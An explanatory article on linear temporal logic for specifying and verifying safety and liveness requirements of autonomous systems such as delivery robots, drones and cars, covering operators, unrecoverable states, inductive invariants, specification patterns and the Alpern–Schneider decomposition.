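# Temporal Logic for Safety Assertions about Autonomous Systems

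## States, runs and the operators of temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements whose truth changes over time. "The robot is moving" means the same thing all day, but it is true at some moments and false at others. Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which turn such statements into claims about a whole course of events. Philosophers and linguists use it to analyse tense, and engineers use it to specify what a circuit, program or machine must do, precisely enough for software to check. The philosopher Arthur Prior gave the subject its modern form in the 1950s, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) as a language for reasoning about programs that run indefinitely.

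### A delivery robot as a system of states

To apply the logic to an autonomous system, one first decides what to record about it. Take a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. Three propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at any given moment, will do for a start:

- moving: the robot's wheels are turning
- person_near: somebody is within two metres of the robot
- stopped: the robot stands still with its brake on

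A state is everything the model records about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, which here means which of the three propositions are true. There are eight combinations, but moving and stopped cannot both be true, so six states remain. In two of these the robot is idling, which means it stands still with the brake off, with or without a person near.

A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. Suppose that people may come and go at any step, and that the robot may switch freely between moving, idling and being stopped, except that it must idle for at least one step between being stopped and moving, because it cannot drive off with the brake on. The model then has 32 transitions. Every state has several possible successors because the model does not specify what the pedestrians and the robot's software will do next.

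*From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) defines a transition system as a set of states W, a set of starting states W₀, a relation R that contains the pair (u, v) whenever the system can pass from u to v, and a labelling V that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. For the robot, W has six members and R has 32 pairs. W₀ can be all six states if observation may begin at any point in the working day.

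A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the system passes through, with a transition from each state to the next. Runs are infinite by convention, so if a robot parks for good, the last state of its run repeats forever. A trace is the finite part of a run recorded so far, such as the robot's log at noon. (Usage varies, and Vardi applies "trace" to infinite sequences.) Because the same trace can be the beginning of many different runs, judging a system while it is still operating is harder than it looks.

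Such a model represents time only as the order of the steps. The basic logic cannot express whether a step lasts a millisecond or a minute. Signal temporal logic (STL), a later extension, adds time limits and numerical measurements.

### The operators and their exact meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) describes linear temporal logic (LTL) as the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. Every proposition is a formula of LTL. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("and"), φ ∨ ψ ("or"), φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ"), Xφ, Fφ, Gφ, φ U ψ and φ W ψ. The formula φ → ψ is false only where φ is true and ψ is false, so it is true wherever φ is false.

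A formula is true or false at a position i of a run, and i serves as "now". A proposition is true at i if it is true in the state sᵢ, and the ordinary connectives work position by position. The temporal operators have these conditions:

- Xφ ("next") is true at i when φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i when ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j.
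- Fφ ("eventually") is true at i when φ is true at some position j ≥ i.
- Gφ ("always") is true at i when φ is true at every position j ≥ i.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true at i when φ U ψ is true at i or Gφ is true at i.

Only X and U are strictly necessary. As Vardi notes, Fφ is the same as "true U φ", and Gφ is the same as ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds if ¬φ never does. A run satisfies a formula when it is true at position 0, and a system satisfies a formula when every run from a starting state does. An LTL formula is true or false of one run at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL, has formulas that express that some run of a given kind exists.

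With the past operator O ("once"), Oφ is true at position i when φ is true at some position j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i. At position 0, Oφ is equivalent to φ because there are no earlier positions, so in practice O appears inside a G.

For each operator, the table shows a run on which an example formula is true and a run on which it is false. The letters m, p and s stand for moving, person_near and stopped, so "sp" is the state in which the robot is stopped with a person near. The last state listed in each run repeats forever.

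| Formula | Reading | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X stopped | In the next state the robot is stopped | m, s | m, m, s |
| F stopped | The robot is stopped now or at some later time | m, m, s | m |
| G ¬person_near | From now on, nobody is ever near | m, m, s | m, mp, s |
| stopped U ¬person_near | The robot stays stopped until nobody is near, and that moment comes | sp, sp, s | sp |
| stopped W ¬person_near | The robot stays stopped until nobody is near, or for ever | sp | sp, p, m |
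| G(stopped → O person_near) | Whenever the robot is stopped, somebody is near or has been | m, mp, sp | m, s, sp |

The rows for U and W differ on one run, in which a person stands in front of the robot and never leaves. The robot correctly waits with its brake on, but the formula with U is false because it requires the person to leave eventually, which the robot cannot control. An engineer who wants to constrain only the robot needs W. Both formulas are true if nobody is near at position 0, because then j = i and there are no earlier positions at which the robot must be stopped.

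F and G include the present, so F stopped is true of a robot that is stopped now. In Prior's tense logic, by contrast, "it will be the case" refers only to later instants and the past operator P only to earlier ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Oφ is therefore equivalent to "φ or Pφ". In LTL, XF stopped expresses the strict future, meaning that the robot is stopped in the next state or a later one.

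Standard LTL has no past operators, and it does not need them to judge runs from their beginning. For example, the last formula in the table is equivalent to ¬stopped W person_near, meaning that the robot does not stop before somebody has come near. More generally, Vardi recounts two theorems showing that LTL can express exactly what first-order logic can express with variables for positions and the relation "earlier than", both with past operators and, for formulas evaluated at position 0, without them. The operator "once" is still convenient, because many safety rules have the form "do this only if that has happened".

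### Evaluating a formula by hand

The requirement G(person_near → F stopped) means that whenever a person is near, the robot is stopped at that moment or later. In the run below, the robot meets a person, stops, releases its brake when the person has gone, and then drives on forever.

| Position | Propositions true there | F stopped | person_near → F stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | moving | true | true |
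| 1 | moving, person_near | true | true |
| 2 | stopped, person_near | true | true |
| 3 | none | false | true |
| 4, then repeated | moving | false | true |

From position 4 onwards, all states are alike and the robot is not stopped in any of them, so F stopped is false there. The earlier positions are easiest to evaluate backwards, because Fφ is true at position i exactly when φ is true at i or Fφ is true at i + 1. The robot is not stopped at position 3, and F stopped is false at 4, so F stopped is false at 3. The robot is stopped at position 2, so F stopped is true there and, by the same rule, at 1 and 0.

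The implication person_near → F stopped holds at positions 1 and 2 because a person is near and F stopped is true. It holds at positions 0, 3 and 4 because nobody is near. Since position 4 represents all later positions, the implication holds throughout the run. G(person_near → F stopped) is therefore true at position 0, so the run satisfies the formula.

Suppose one entry changes, so that a person is near the robot at position 4, where the state repeats forever. F stopped is still false there, so the implication and the whole formula are false. The stop at position 2 does not change this, because F at position 4 covers only position 4 and later positions. However, a single stop can satisfy the requirement for any number of earlier encounters. A robot that drives past forty people without stopping and then stops at the depot in the evening satisfies the formula, because F sets no deadline.

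### From tense logic to programs

According to Vardi, Prior was interested in the conflict between free will and a deity who knows the entire future, and his wife Mary remembered him waking her one night in 1953 to tell her that one could make a formalised tense logic. He was not thinking of machines when he began. He lectured on tense logic at Oxford in 1955–6 and published it in 1957 as *Time and Modality*. *Tense & temporality*, Astarte's history of how these ideas reached computing, stresses Prior's conviction that a sentence such as "Socrates is sitting" is complete and can be interpreted without adding "at time t". The delivery robot's propositions are of this kind. By 1967 Prior had noticed that logics of discrete time would suit "the working of a digital computer". A year later Hans Kamp introduced "until" in his doctoral dissertation.

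How the idea reached Pnueli is less clear. According to the obituary excerpted in History News Network's *Amir Pnueli, Pioneer of Temporal Logic, Dies at 68*, he came across Prior's work. Astarte traces the idea through research by Zohar Manna and Rod Burstall on proving that programs terminate. Pnueli's paper does not cite Prior and takes its logic from a 1971 textbook by Rescher and Urquhart, so the debt to Prior was probably at least partly indirect.

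When Pnueli wrote, existing proof methods dealt with programs that have a beginning and an end, and treated a program as correct if it halted with the right output for each input. But for an operating system or a real-time controller, halting is, in Pnueli's words, "rather an abnormal situation", so there is no final result to check. He proposed to state correctness as a claim about how the program behaves throughout its execution. He defined a system broadly, as a set of states, a transition relation and an initial state. The definition required only that the system change in discrete steps, and he counted "robot driving programs" among the systems it covered.

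Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of claim. An invariance, written Gp, is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. One of his examples is that two programs are never both in the section of code that only one of them may execute at a time. An eventuality has the form G(p → Fq), and his example is an operating system that eventually grants every request. The hand-worked formula about the robot has the same form. The year before, he and Nissim Francez had written such claims with an explicit variable for clock time, but he now thought that device too powerful because it might obscure which properties of time a proof depends on.

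Pnueli's 1977 paper has only the operators F and G, with no X, U or past operators, although accounts of LTL, including Vardi's, usually credit it with the whole logic. Pnueli knew that this left things out. He mentioned a fairness rule, that the first user to request a resource gets it first, and response within ten milliseconds, but set both aside.

Pnueli proved invariances by induction, showing that p is true in the initial state and that every transition preserves it. For systems with finitely many states, he showed that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula holds. His procedure for G(p → Fq) deletes every state in which q is true, then looks for a reachable state with p true from which the system can still run forever. Every run satisfies the formula exactly when there is no such state. Pnueli counted only runs in which each component of the program keeps getting its turn.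 In the robot example, the procedure deletes the two stopped states. The state in which the robot is moving with a person near remains, and it has a transition to itself, so the model as described fails the requirement. The robot's software would have to prevent the robot from staying in that state forever.

Invariance is the simplest kind of safety property, and eventuality is the simplest kind of liveness property. A safety property is a requirement whose violations can always be detected in a finite trace. If a robot violates G ¬(moving ∧ person_near), for example, its log contains a state in which it was moving with a person near. A liveness property is a requirement that no finite trace can violate, because the required event may still happen later. For example, a robot that has driven past several people without stopping has not yet violated G(person_near → F stopped), because it may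 still stop.

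## What a check of a single moment misses

A single state can prove that the delivery robot has broken the rule G ¬(moving ∧ person_near). The rule is an invariant (Pnueli's word was "invariance") and constrains each state separately, so an inspector can test it by looking at the robot at any moment. Under many other requirements, whether a state is acceptable can depend on what happened before it or on whether the system can still leave it.

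### Order, obligations and duration

Suppose that the robot may unlock its lid only after the recipient has entered a code. Let approval be true in the state in which the recipient enters the code, and action in the state in which the robot unlocks the lid. The rule "no action before approval" is then G(action → O approval). Compare two runs:

- Run A: nothing, approval, action, then nothing forever
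- Run B: nothing, action, approval, then nothing forever

Run A satisfies the rule and run B violates it, yet both pass through the same three states. Any condition on single states that accepts every state of run A also accepts every state of run B, so no invariant over these propositions can express the rule. Even an inspector who examines every state of run B will find nothing that does not also occur in run A, unless the inspector keeps a record of earlier states.

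This kind of history can matter in real accidents. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a 2020 incident in which unreliable GPS and compass signals made a small drone switch automatically from position control to a degraded mode that holds only its attitude. The operator, at first unaware of the change, lost control and crashed. In 2022 another pilot reportedly lost control after connection problems that followed a mode switch, and the drone hit a crewed aircraft on a wildfire mission. There is nothing unusual about a drone in attitude-hold mode with an operator at the controls if the operator selected that mode, so a rule against the 2020 accident would have to relate the mode to whether the operator already knew of the change.

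A check of a single moment also cannot test a limit on duration. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives rules for a surveillance drone that flies between waypoints. The drone may fly only to a waypoint directly connected to its present one, which takes two successive states to test. It must also leave a restricted operating zone within two time steps. If zone means that the drone is inside such a zone, one way to write the rule is G(zone → (X ¬zone ∨ XX ¬zone)), which forbids three zone states in a row. A photograph of the drone inside the zone does not show whether it has been there for one state or three.

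Other rules for the same drone create obligations, such as that it should return to a designated landing site within ten time steps of a low-battery warning. Being far from the site with a low battery is acceptable seven steps after the warning but a violation eleven steps after it. The deadline makes this obligation a safety property. An obligation without a deadline, such as visiting a waypoint at some time after a ground sensor reports a target, is a liveness property.

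### States with no way out

In the examples so far, the missing information is about the past. Recognizing an unrecoverable state requires information about the future, because nothing bad has happened yet but no available action can prevent a bad outcome.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a broken-down lorry 30 m ahead, and it can brake at up to 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a constant braking rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 400/12, or 33.3 m, so the car is 3.3 m too close to stop in time. If it brakes at full strength from this moment on, it hits the lorry after about 2.3 seconds at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s. Until the impact, every state satisfies "the car has not collided".

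A sixth of a second earlier, the gap was 33.3 m and full braking would have been just enough to stop the car in time. At 18.9 m/s, the car could stop within the same 30 m with 23 cm to spare. The calculation assumes that the brakes act at once. If they take half a second to act, a car at 20 m/s travels another 10 m and needs 43.3 m in all.

The car's speed and its gap to the lorry at one moment are enough to show that braking alone can't prevent a collision. A check for whether the car has collided misses this because it doesn't calculate where the available actions lead. The result of that calculation also depends on which actions are available, since the car might still steer round the lorry if the next lane is free.

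*Inevitable collision states* introduced the concept of an inevitable collision state, which it defined as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, taking into account the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) defines the set of such states, X_ric, as every state from which the robot later enters X_obs, the set of states in collision, under every possible sequence of actions. If the robot has no momentum and can halt instantly, the two sets are equal, and a check for collisions misses nothing. Momentum makes X_ric larger. In LaValle's example, a point of mass 1 moves along a line under a force between −1 and 1. At speed v it needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop, so the region grows with the square of the speed.

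Under this definition, a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley is not in the region, because it can stop and stay there, even though it will never complete its journey. A small aeroplane that flies into a cave may be in the region as soon as it enters, because it cannot stop in the air. An aeroplane still outside the cave may also be in the region if it can no longer avoid flying in.

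### Finding unrecoverable states by deletion

For a system with finitely many states, a short algorithm finds all the unrecoverable ones:

1. Start with the set of all states in which no collision has occurred.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, S₀ is the set of non-colliding states, and Sₙ₊₁ contains the states in Sₙ from which some action leads to a state in Sₙ. The algorithm stops when Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ, which must happen because a finite set can shrink only finitely many times.

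In a simplified version of the car, the gap d to the obstacle is between 0 and 5 cells and the speed v is between 0 and 3 cells per step, which gives 24 states. At each step the car picks a new speed v' between 0 and 3 that differs from v by at most 1, and the gap shrinks by v'. A gap of 0 means the car is in the cell next to the obstacle, which is still safe. The car collides if the gap would fall below 0.

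In the first round, the algorithm deletes the state (d, v) = (0, 2), because the car can slow down only to 1, which takes it into the obstacle. It also deletes (0, 3) and (1, 3), because a car at speed 3 must move at least 2 cells. The state (2, 3) remains after this round, since the car can slow to 2 and reach (0, 2) without colliding. The second round deletes (2, 3), because (0, 2) is gone and no other action leads to a remaining state. The third round deletes nothing, and 20 of the 24 states remain.

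| Gap | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | remains | remains | deleted in round 1 | deleted in round 1 |
| 1 | remains | remains | remains | deleted in round 1 |
| 2 | remains | remains | remains | deleted in round 2 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | remains | remains | remains | remains |

The round in which a state disappears is the largest number of steps the car can take from that state before it has collided. From each remaining state, some action leads to another remaining state, so the car can avoid a collision forever. A car at speed v that slows down as fast as it can covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 cells, or v(v − 1)/2, so the remaining states are exactly those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. This bound grows quadratically, as in LaValle's example.

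A controller can also use the result to determine which actions to avoid. At (5, 3) the car may not keep its speed, because that leads to (2, 3), where it would still have two free cells ahead but could not stop in time. It has to slow to 2, which leads to (3, 2). A program called a shield can use such a table to block unsafe actions during operation.

So far only the car makes choices. If other things move, step 2 has to delete every state in which no action is safe against all their possible moves. Computer scientists call this version a safety game and the set of remaining states its winning region. Suppose the obstacle may roll one cell towards the car at any step, and the car cannot reverse. The first round deletes all states with a gap of 0, and later rounds delete states with larger and larger gaps. After six rounds no state is left, because a car that can only stop has no strategy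 that works forever against an obstacle that may keep coming.

This outcome is not specific to the small grid. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, ensuring safety forever is not possible in general once the environment changes, although the paper's method does so in two special cases. When it is not possible, a designer can still require something weaker, such as that the robot avoid collisions for the next ten seconds, or that it be standing still when one occurs.

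The remaining set is also called a controlled invariant set in control theory, and it is closely related to the viability kernel in viability theory. Computing it for a real vehicle is much harder than for the grid. If six quantities describe the vehicle and each is divided into 100 values, there are 10¹² states. LaValle judged that there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region, and noted that sampling-based planners do not compute it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* criticises most earlier approximations as either overly conservative or unable to guarantee safety. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) calculate sets of reachable states instead of trying a sample of inputs. A sample can make a state look hopeless because it omits the one manoeuvre that would avoid a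 collision. Their example algorithm is for static environments, so it does not cover pedestrians or traffic.

### Invariants that hold but are not inductive

Unrecoverable states also complicate proofs. An invariant p is inductive if it passes both steps of Pnueli's proof by induction, which require that p is true in the initial state and that every transition preserves it. The second step covers every state in which p is true, including those the system never reaches, so an invariant can hold without being inductive.

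Suppose the car on the grid starts at (5, 3) and its software performs an emergency stop, reducing the speed by 1 at each step. The car passes through (3, 2) and (2, 1), then stays at (2, 0). It never collides, so "no collision" is an invariant. But the induction fails at (0, 2), a state without a collision whose only transition leads to one. Although the car never reaches that state from (5, 3), the second step of the induction must cover every state that satisfies "no collision".

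The remedy is to prove something stronger. Let q be the condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. It is true at (5, 3), because 5 ≥ 3. If it is true at speed v ≥ 1, the next step reduces the speed to v − 1 and the gap to d − (v − 1), which is at least

v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2.

That is exactly what q requires at the new speed. At speed 0 nothing changes. So q is inductive, and since it implies d ≥ 0, the car never collides. q is also the condition that describes the 20 remaining states.

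One can check a system with four reachable states by listing them. Induction becomes worthwhile when there are too many states to list, or infinitely many, as with an aircraft whose speed and angles vary continuously. For continuous systems, engineers often look for a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The system must start on one side of a boundary value, all dangerous states must lie on the other side, and no motion may cross from the first side to the second. The set of states on the starting side is then an inductive invariant.

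Engineers can test a proposed barrier function by searching for a state from which the system crosses the boundary. They write a formula that describes such a crossing and use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that searches for values that make a formula about numbers true. *Formal verification of octorotor flight envelope using barrier functions and SMT solving* (2021) applies this approach to a drone with eight rotors, using a solver called dReal. If dReal returns "UNSAT", it has proved that no values satisfy the formula, so no such crossing exists. If it returns "δ-SAT", it also gives a range of values that satisfy the formula up to a numerical tolerance. In general, one cannot tell from the range whether it contains an exact solution, so the result may be a false alarm. Engineers can sample values from the range to look for a real violation.

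### A drone mission judged by recoverability

Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, build recoverability into the definition of failure. They verify the mission of a single drone whose policy (its rules for what to do next) is already fixed. Their model has an initial state, intermediate navigation states, a landing state and an emergency state. The emergency state represents mission failure and corresponds to "loss of safe recoverability". The drone moves in discrete steps through a bounded three-dimensional space as its battery runs down, and it must avoid obstacles and no-fly zones and stay within altitude limits.

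Testers usually check such a policy by simulating it on a number of maps, but even a small map has too many possible layouts to simulate them all. A cube with ten cells along each side has 1,000 cells, and three identical one-cell obstacles can occupy it in about 166 million ways. Ul Ain and colleagues instead leave the map unknown. They limit the total number of obstacles and no-fly zones, and ask an SMT solver whether any execution of the mission on any map within those limits violates the requirements. If the solver returns "SAT", it also provides the map and the drone's trajectory as a counterexample. "UNSAT" means the policy meets the requirements on every map within the limits.

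The method extends bounded model checking, which searches for violations in executions of up to a fixed number of steps. Whether the search finds a failure can depend on when the failure is defined to begin. For example, a drone might have enough charge for 12 more steps when its nearest permitted landing site is 14 steps away. A ten-step search for crashes would find nothing because the drone would still be flying when the search ended, whereas a search for lost recoverability would find the failure at step 0.

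Ul Ain and colleagues report that, in their evaluation, their method covered whole families of maps and extracted counterexamples, for environments within set bounds. An "UNSAT" answer means that every map within those bounds has been checked, which sampling cannot achieve. The answer does not apply to a map with even one obstacle more than the limit. The model also works at the mission level, so it excludes flight dynamics like those in the octorotor study.

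The deletion algorithm checks whether any action could still save the system, whereas Ul Ain and colleagues check whether one particular policy can fail. A policy can fail even from a recoverable state. On the grid, a car at (3, 3) avoids the obstacle if it brakes at once, but a policy that waits one step takes it to (0, 3), where it can no longer stop in time. Their check is also only as accurate as the model's transitions into the emergency state. If the model entered that state only when the battery was nearly empty, the check would miss the imaginary drone's failure until many steps after the last chance to land.

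### Adding memory to the state

A critic could reply that these difficulties come from recording too little, and that checking single moments is enough once the state includes the relevant history. This is correct for a large class of requirements, since any safety property that LTL can express becomes an invariant when a suitable finite memory is added to the state.

One bit, `approved`, is enough for "no action before approval". It starts as false, becomes true in the state where the recipient enters the code, and stays true. The rule becomes the invariant `G(action → approved)`. With this bit, the two runs from the beginning of the section no longer consist of the same states.

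| Position | Run A | approved in run A | Run B | approved in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | false | nothing | false |
| 1 | approval | true | action | false |
| 2 | action | true | approval | true |
| 3, then repeated | nothing | true | nothing | true |

At position 1 of run B, action is true and approved is false, so that single enlarged state proves the violation. The restricted-zone rule needs a counter of successive steps in the zone, running from 0 to 3, where 3 is a violation. A counter with twelve values is enough for the battery rule: one for "no return due", ten for the steps elapsed, and one for "too late".

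The critic's point is sound enough that verification tools use it. They translate a formula into an automaton, a finite machine whose current state is the memory, and run it alongside the model. But the temporal rule is still there in the instructions for updating the memory, and someone must get these right. The bit `approved` never returns to false, so one code authorises every later opening of the lid, as the formula G(action → O approval) also permits. If each opening requires its own code, the bit must return to false after each action. A reader can easily miss that decision in a line of code, so it helps to have a temporal formula to check the code against.

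Storing the bit and the two counters also multiplies the number of states by up to 2 × 4 × 12 = 96. Some short rules need far more memory. If a drone may transmit only when it had authorisation exactly ten steps earlier, the memory has to record whether the drone was authorised at each of the last ten steps, which can form 1,024 different patterns. For twenty steps, there are 1,048,576. In the worst case, the number of memory values is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

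Some safety properties that LTL cannot express need unlimited memory to check. One example is the rule that the robot must never have unlocked its lid more times than recipients have entered codes. The rule involves only two propositions, and it is a safety property because any violation shows up in a finite trace. But checking it requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit, so no finite memory is enough.

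The memory must also start recording when the run begins. An inspector who arrives halfway through and finds the lid open does not know whether `approved` should be true. Checking an enlarged state amounts to checking a summary of the whole trace, so an incomplete or inaccurate record can make the verdict wrong.

Some states are unrecoverable even when the state includes memory of the past. For example, if the surveillance drone has spent two successive steps in a restricted zone and is two moves from the nearest exit, it has not yet broken the rule, but it will at the next step whatever it does. The deletion algorithm can find such states only if it is run on the enlarged states, which include the counter.

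No amount of memory added to the state can turn a liveness property into an invariant, unless no run violates the property, in which case it doesn't need checking. If a run did violate the property, the invariant would be false at some position in that run. The memory at that position depends only on the trace so far, so every continuation of that trace would also violate the property. This is impossible because every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies a liveness property.

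When the model is finite, a checker can still show that a robot will eventually stop for a person by checking individual states. If the robot can go forever without stopping, it must at some point return to an earlier state, and it can then repeat that loop indefinitely. The checker therefore guesses a state, stores a copy of it, and searches for a return to it with no stop in between. The absence of such a return is an invariant of the model enlarged to include the copy. But because the copy may be any state, the number of states roughly squares, so a million states become a trillion. The method also works only on a model in advance. In the log of a robot at work, a repeated state doesn't prove that the robot will never stop, because it may still leave the loop.

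To get a verdict while the system is running, engineers can replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as 30 steps, and count the steps. This makes the requirement a safety property, but also makes it stricter. A robot that always stops 31 steps after meeting a person satisfies G(person_near → F stopped) but can violate the version with the deadline.

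## Assertions that persist, expire or return

An engineer changes the rule by replacing "the robot eventually stops" with "the robot stops within 30 steps". More often, the rule stays the same and only the facts change. For example, "the robot is stopped" switches between true and false many times a day while G(person_near → F stopped) stays in force. Some duties also begin and end during a run, such as keeping the motors off while a technician works on the robot.

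One fixed formula can handle both changing facts and temporary duties, because its operators can refer to the events that start and end a duty. It can even include a change of rule, provided that somebody has planned the change. If a limit of 4 km/h is going to replace one of 6 km/h, the operator can write

(below_6 W switch) ∧ G(switch → G below_4)

where switch marks the moment of the change. But if the operator thinks of the new limit only while the robot is out on its round, the formula already in force cannot contain it. Somebody then has to decide what happens to any duty that the old rule has left unfinished.

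### Duties that begin and end

The formula G below_120 keeps a drone under 120 metres for the whole run, and no event can lift it.

A duty that expires needs W. Suppose that a drone may not enter a restricted area before it has clearance, where entry and exit are true in the states in which the drone crosses the boundary. The formula ¬entry W clearance is in force from the start of the run and expires at the first clearance. If clearance never comes, the drone has to stay out forever. After the first clearance, however, the drone may come and go as it likes. To make the duty return after every visit, the engineer adds

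G(exit → (¬entry W clearance)).

The rule for the technician has the same form, G(start → (motors_off W done)). The technician presses one button to begin and another when finished, and the requirement applies again after any later start. The motors must already be off in the state where start is true, but they may turn again in the state where done becomes true. To require them to be off in that state too, an engineer can write motors_off W (done ∧ motors_off). The formula also does not distinguish between technicians, so if two press start and one presses done, the motors may turn while the other is still working. Each technician therefore needs a separate pair of propositions.

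A response formula, G(p → F q), creates a duty whenever p holds, and the duty ends when q next holds. The duty is to bring q about, unlike the maintenance rule, which forbids something for a time.

### Recurrence and stability

The formula GF p (recurrence) means that p is true infinitely often, since at every position p is true then or later. FG p (stability) means that p is always true from some position onwards. For a security drone, GF docked requires it to keep coming back to its dock, and FG docked requires it to dock at some point and never leave again.

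The table evaluates four formulas on three runs, each of which begins with the drone in the air.

| Formula | Docks once, then flies forever | Docks at every tenth step, forever | Flies for 1,000 steps, then stays docked |
|---|---|---|---|
| F docked | true | true | true |
| GF docked | false | true | true |
| FG docked | false | false | true |
| G docked | false | false | false |

Any run that satisfies FG docked (stability) also satisfies GF docked (recurrence), but not the other way round. A run in which the drone docks only at every tenth step satisfies GF docked but not FG docked. A run fails GF docked exactly when it satisfies FG ¬docked, which means that from some point on the drone never docks.

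Neither formula specifies how often something must happen. A drone that docks after one hour, then after two more, then four, and keeps doubling the interval forever satisfies GF docked, even though the intervals would soon exceed its battery life.

Response is closely related to recurrence. Call a request pending if no grant has come since it was made. Then G(request → F grant) is true exactly when there are infinitely many positions with no request pending. This explains why GF p is the standard form of a "response" property in Zohar Manna and Pnueli's classification of temporal formulas, which the course slides *SPECS Patterns* summarise. The standard form of a "persistence" property is FG p.

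### Scopes and patterns

Such formulas quickly become hard to write correctly. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett gave the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and its doors opening there. Expressing this requirement in LTL takes five nested untils. They proposed that engineers instead choose a pattern from a catalogue and combine it with a scope, the part of the run in which the pattern has to hold.

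The table applies each of the five scopes to the requirement that a drone's camera is off. Entry and exit again mark the boundary of the restricted area.

| Scope | Formula |
|---|---|
| The whole run | G off |
| Before the first exit | F exit → (off U exit) |
| After entry | G(entry → G off) |
| Between entry and exit | G((entry ∧ F exit) → (off U exit)) |
| After entry until exit | G(entry → (off W exit)) |

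Each scope includes the state that opens it and excludes the state that closes it. Dwyer and colleagues chose this convention because it is relatively easy to encode and was the most common one in the specifications they studied.

The last two rows differ only for a drone that enters and never leaves, perhaps because it has crashed or landed inside. The "between" formula then requires nothing, so the camera may record forever, while the "after until" formula requires it to stay off. People usually want the "after until" reading for a safety rule, though the word "between" in an English requirement suggests the other.

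The catalogue has eight patterns. Four concern whether something occurs within the scope: absence (never), universality (throughout), existence (at least once) and bounded existence (a limited number of times). The other four concern order. In precedence, one event must come before another, and in response, one must follow another. Two chain patterns extend precedence and response to sequences of events. The clearance rule is a case of precedence, although the catalogue's formulas are stricter and do not allow the clearance and the entry in the same state.

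Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether people write requirements of these kinds. The sources included published papers, other researchers and student projects, and the subjects ranged from communication protocols to avionics and databases. The team matched 511 of the specifications (92%) to a pattern.

| Pattern | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Response | 245 |
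| Universality | 119 |
| Absence | 85 |
| Existence | 26 |
| Precedence | 26 |
| Response chain | 8 |
| Bounded existence | 1 |
| Precedence chain | 1 |
| No match | 44 |

Response, universality and absence make up about four-fifths of the sample, and 438 of the specifications apply to the whole run.

The 92% is probably somewhat too high. Dwyer and colleagues did the matching themselves, and they, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications. Of these, 139 were written after the catalogue existed, and all of them matched. Without those, 372 of 416 matched, or 89%, which is still high. The catalogue may also have changed what people wrote. In the group's own specifications, the share with a scope other than the whole run rose from 5% to 33% after the catalogue was created. Perhaps engineers had been leaving out temporary duties because they were awkward to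 write, but Dwyer and colleagues warn that the sample is small. They also did not test whether patterns make specifications more accurate.

### What a finite trace can settle

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), published the same year as Pnueli's paper on temporal logic. In Lamport's paper, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He explained in a later note on the paper that he meant them to generalise the older notions of partial correctness (if the program halts, its answer is right) and termination (the program halts). He took the two words from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling concurrent systems, where they have similar but formally different meanings.

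Lamport's main example has one process that puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another that takes them out. The safety property is that neither process adds to a full buffer or takes from an empty one. He proved it for all executions, including unrealistic ones in which only one process runs. But those executions break liveness. If only the first process runs, it fills the buffer and then waits forever, and no more messages reach the second process.

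"Something will not happen" is still informal. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact by asking what one can determine from a finite trace. It treats a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. Let α be a finite trace, β an infinite sequence of states, and αβ the run that begins with α and continues with β.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P begins with some α such that αβ violates P for every β.
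- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. If a drone enters the restricted area without clearance, no continuation makes ¬entry W clearance true. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite trace. Whatever the drone has done so far, it could still dock and stay docked, which would satisfy both GF docked and FG docked.

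In these definitions, β may be any sequence of states, even one the system could never produce. The car that is too close to the lorry to stop has therefore not yet violated "no collision", because β could be a sequence in which it halts at once. The definitions take only the requirement into account, but whether a state is unrecoverable also depends on the system.

The operators in a formula do not determine its class. The camera rule with the "between" scope contains both F and U, yet it is a safety property. Any violation consists of an entry, a state with the camera on, and an exit, and after the exit no continuation can repair it. An observer who sees the drone filming inside the area cannot report a violation until the drone leaves, since it might stay there forever.

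### Splitting any requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, a run can violate stopped U ¬person_near in two ways. The robot may release its brake while a person is still near, which can be detected immediately, or the person may never leave, which no finite trace can establish. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

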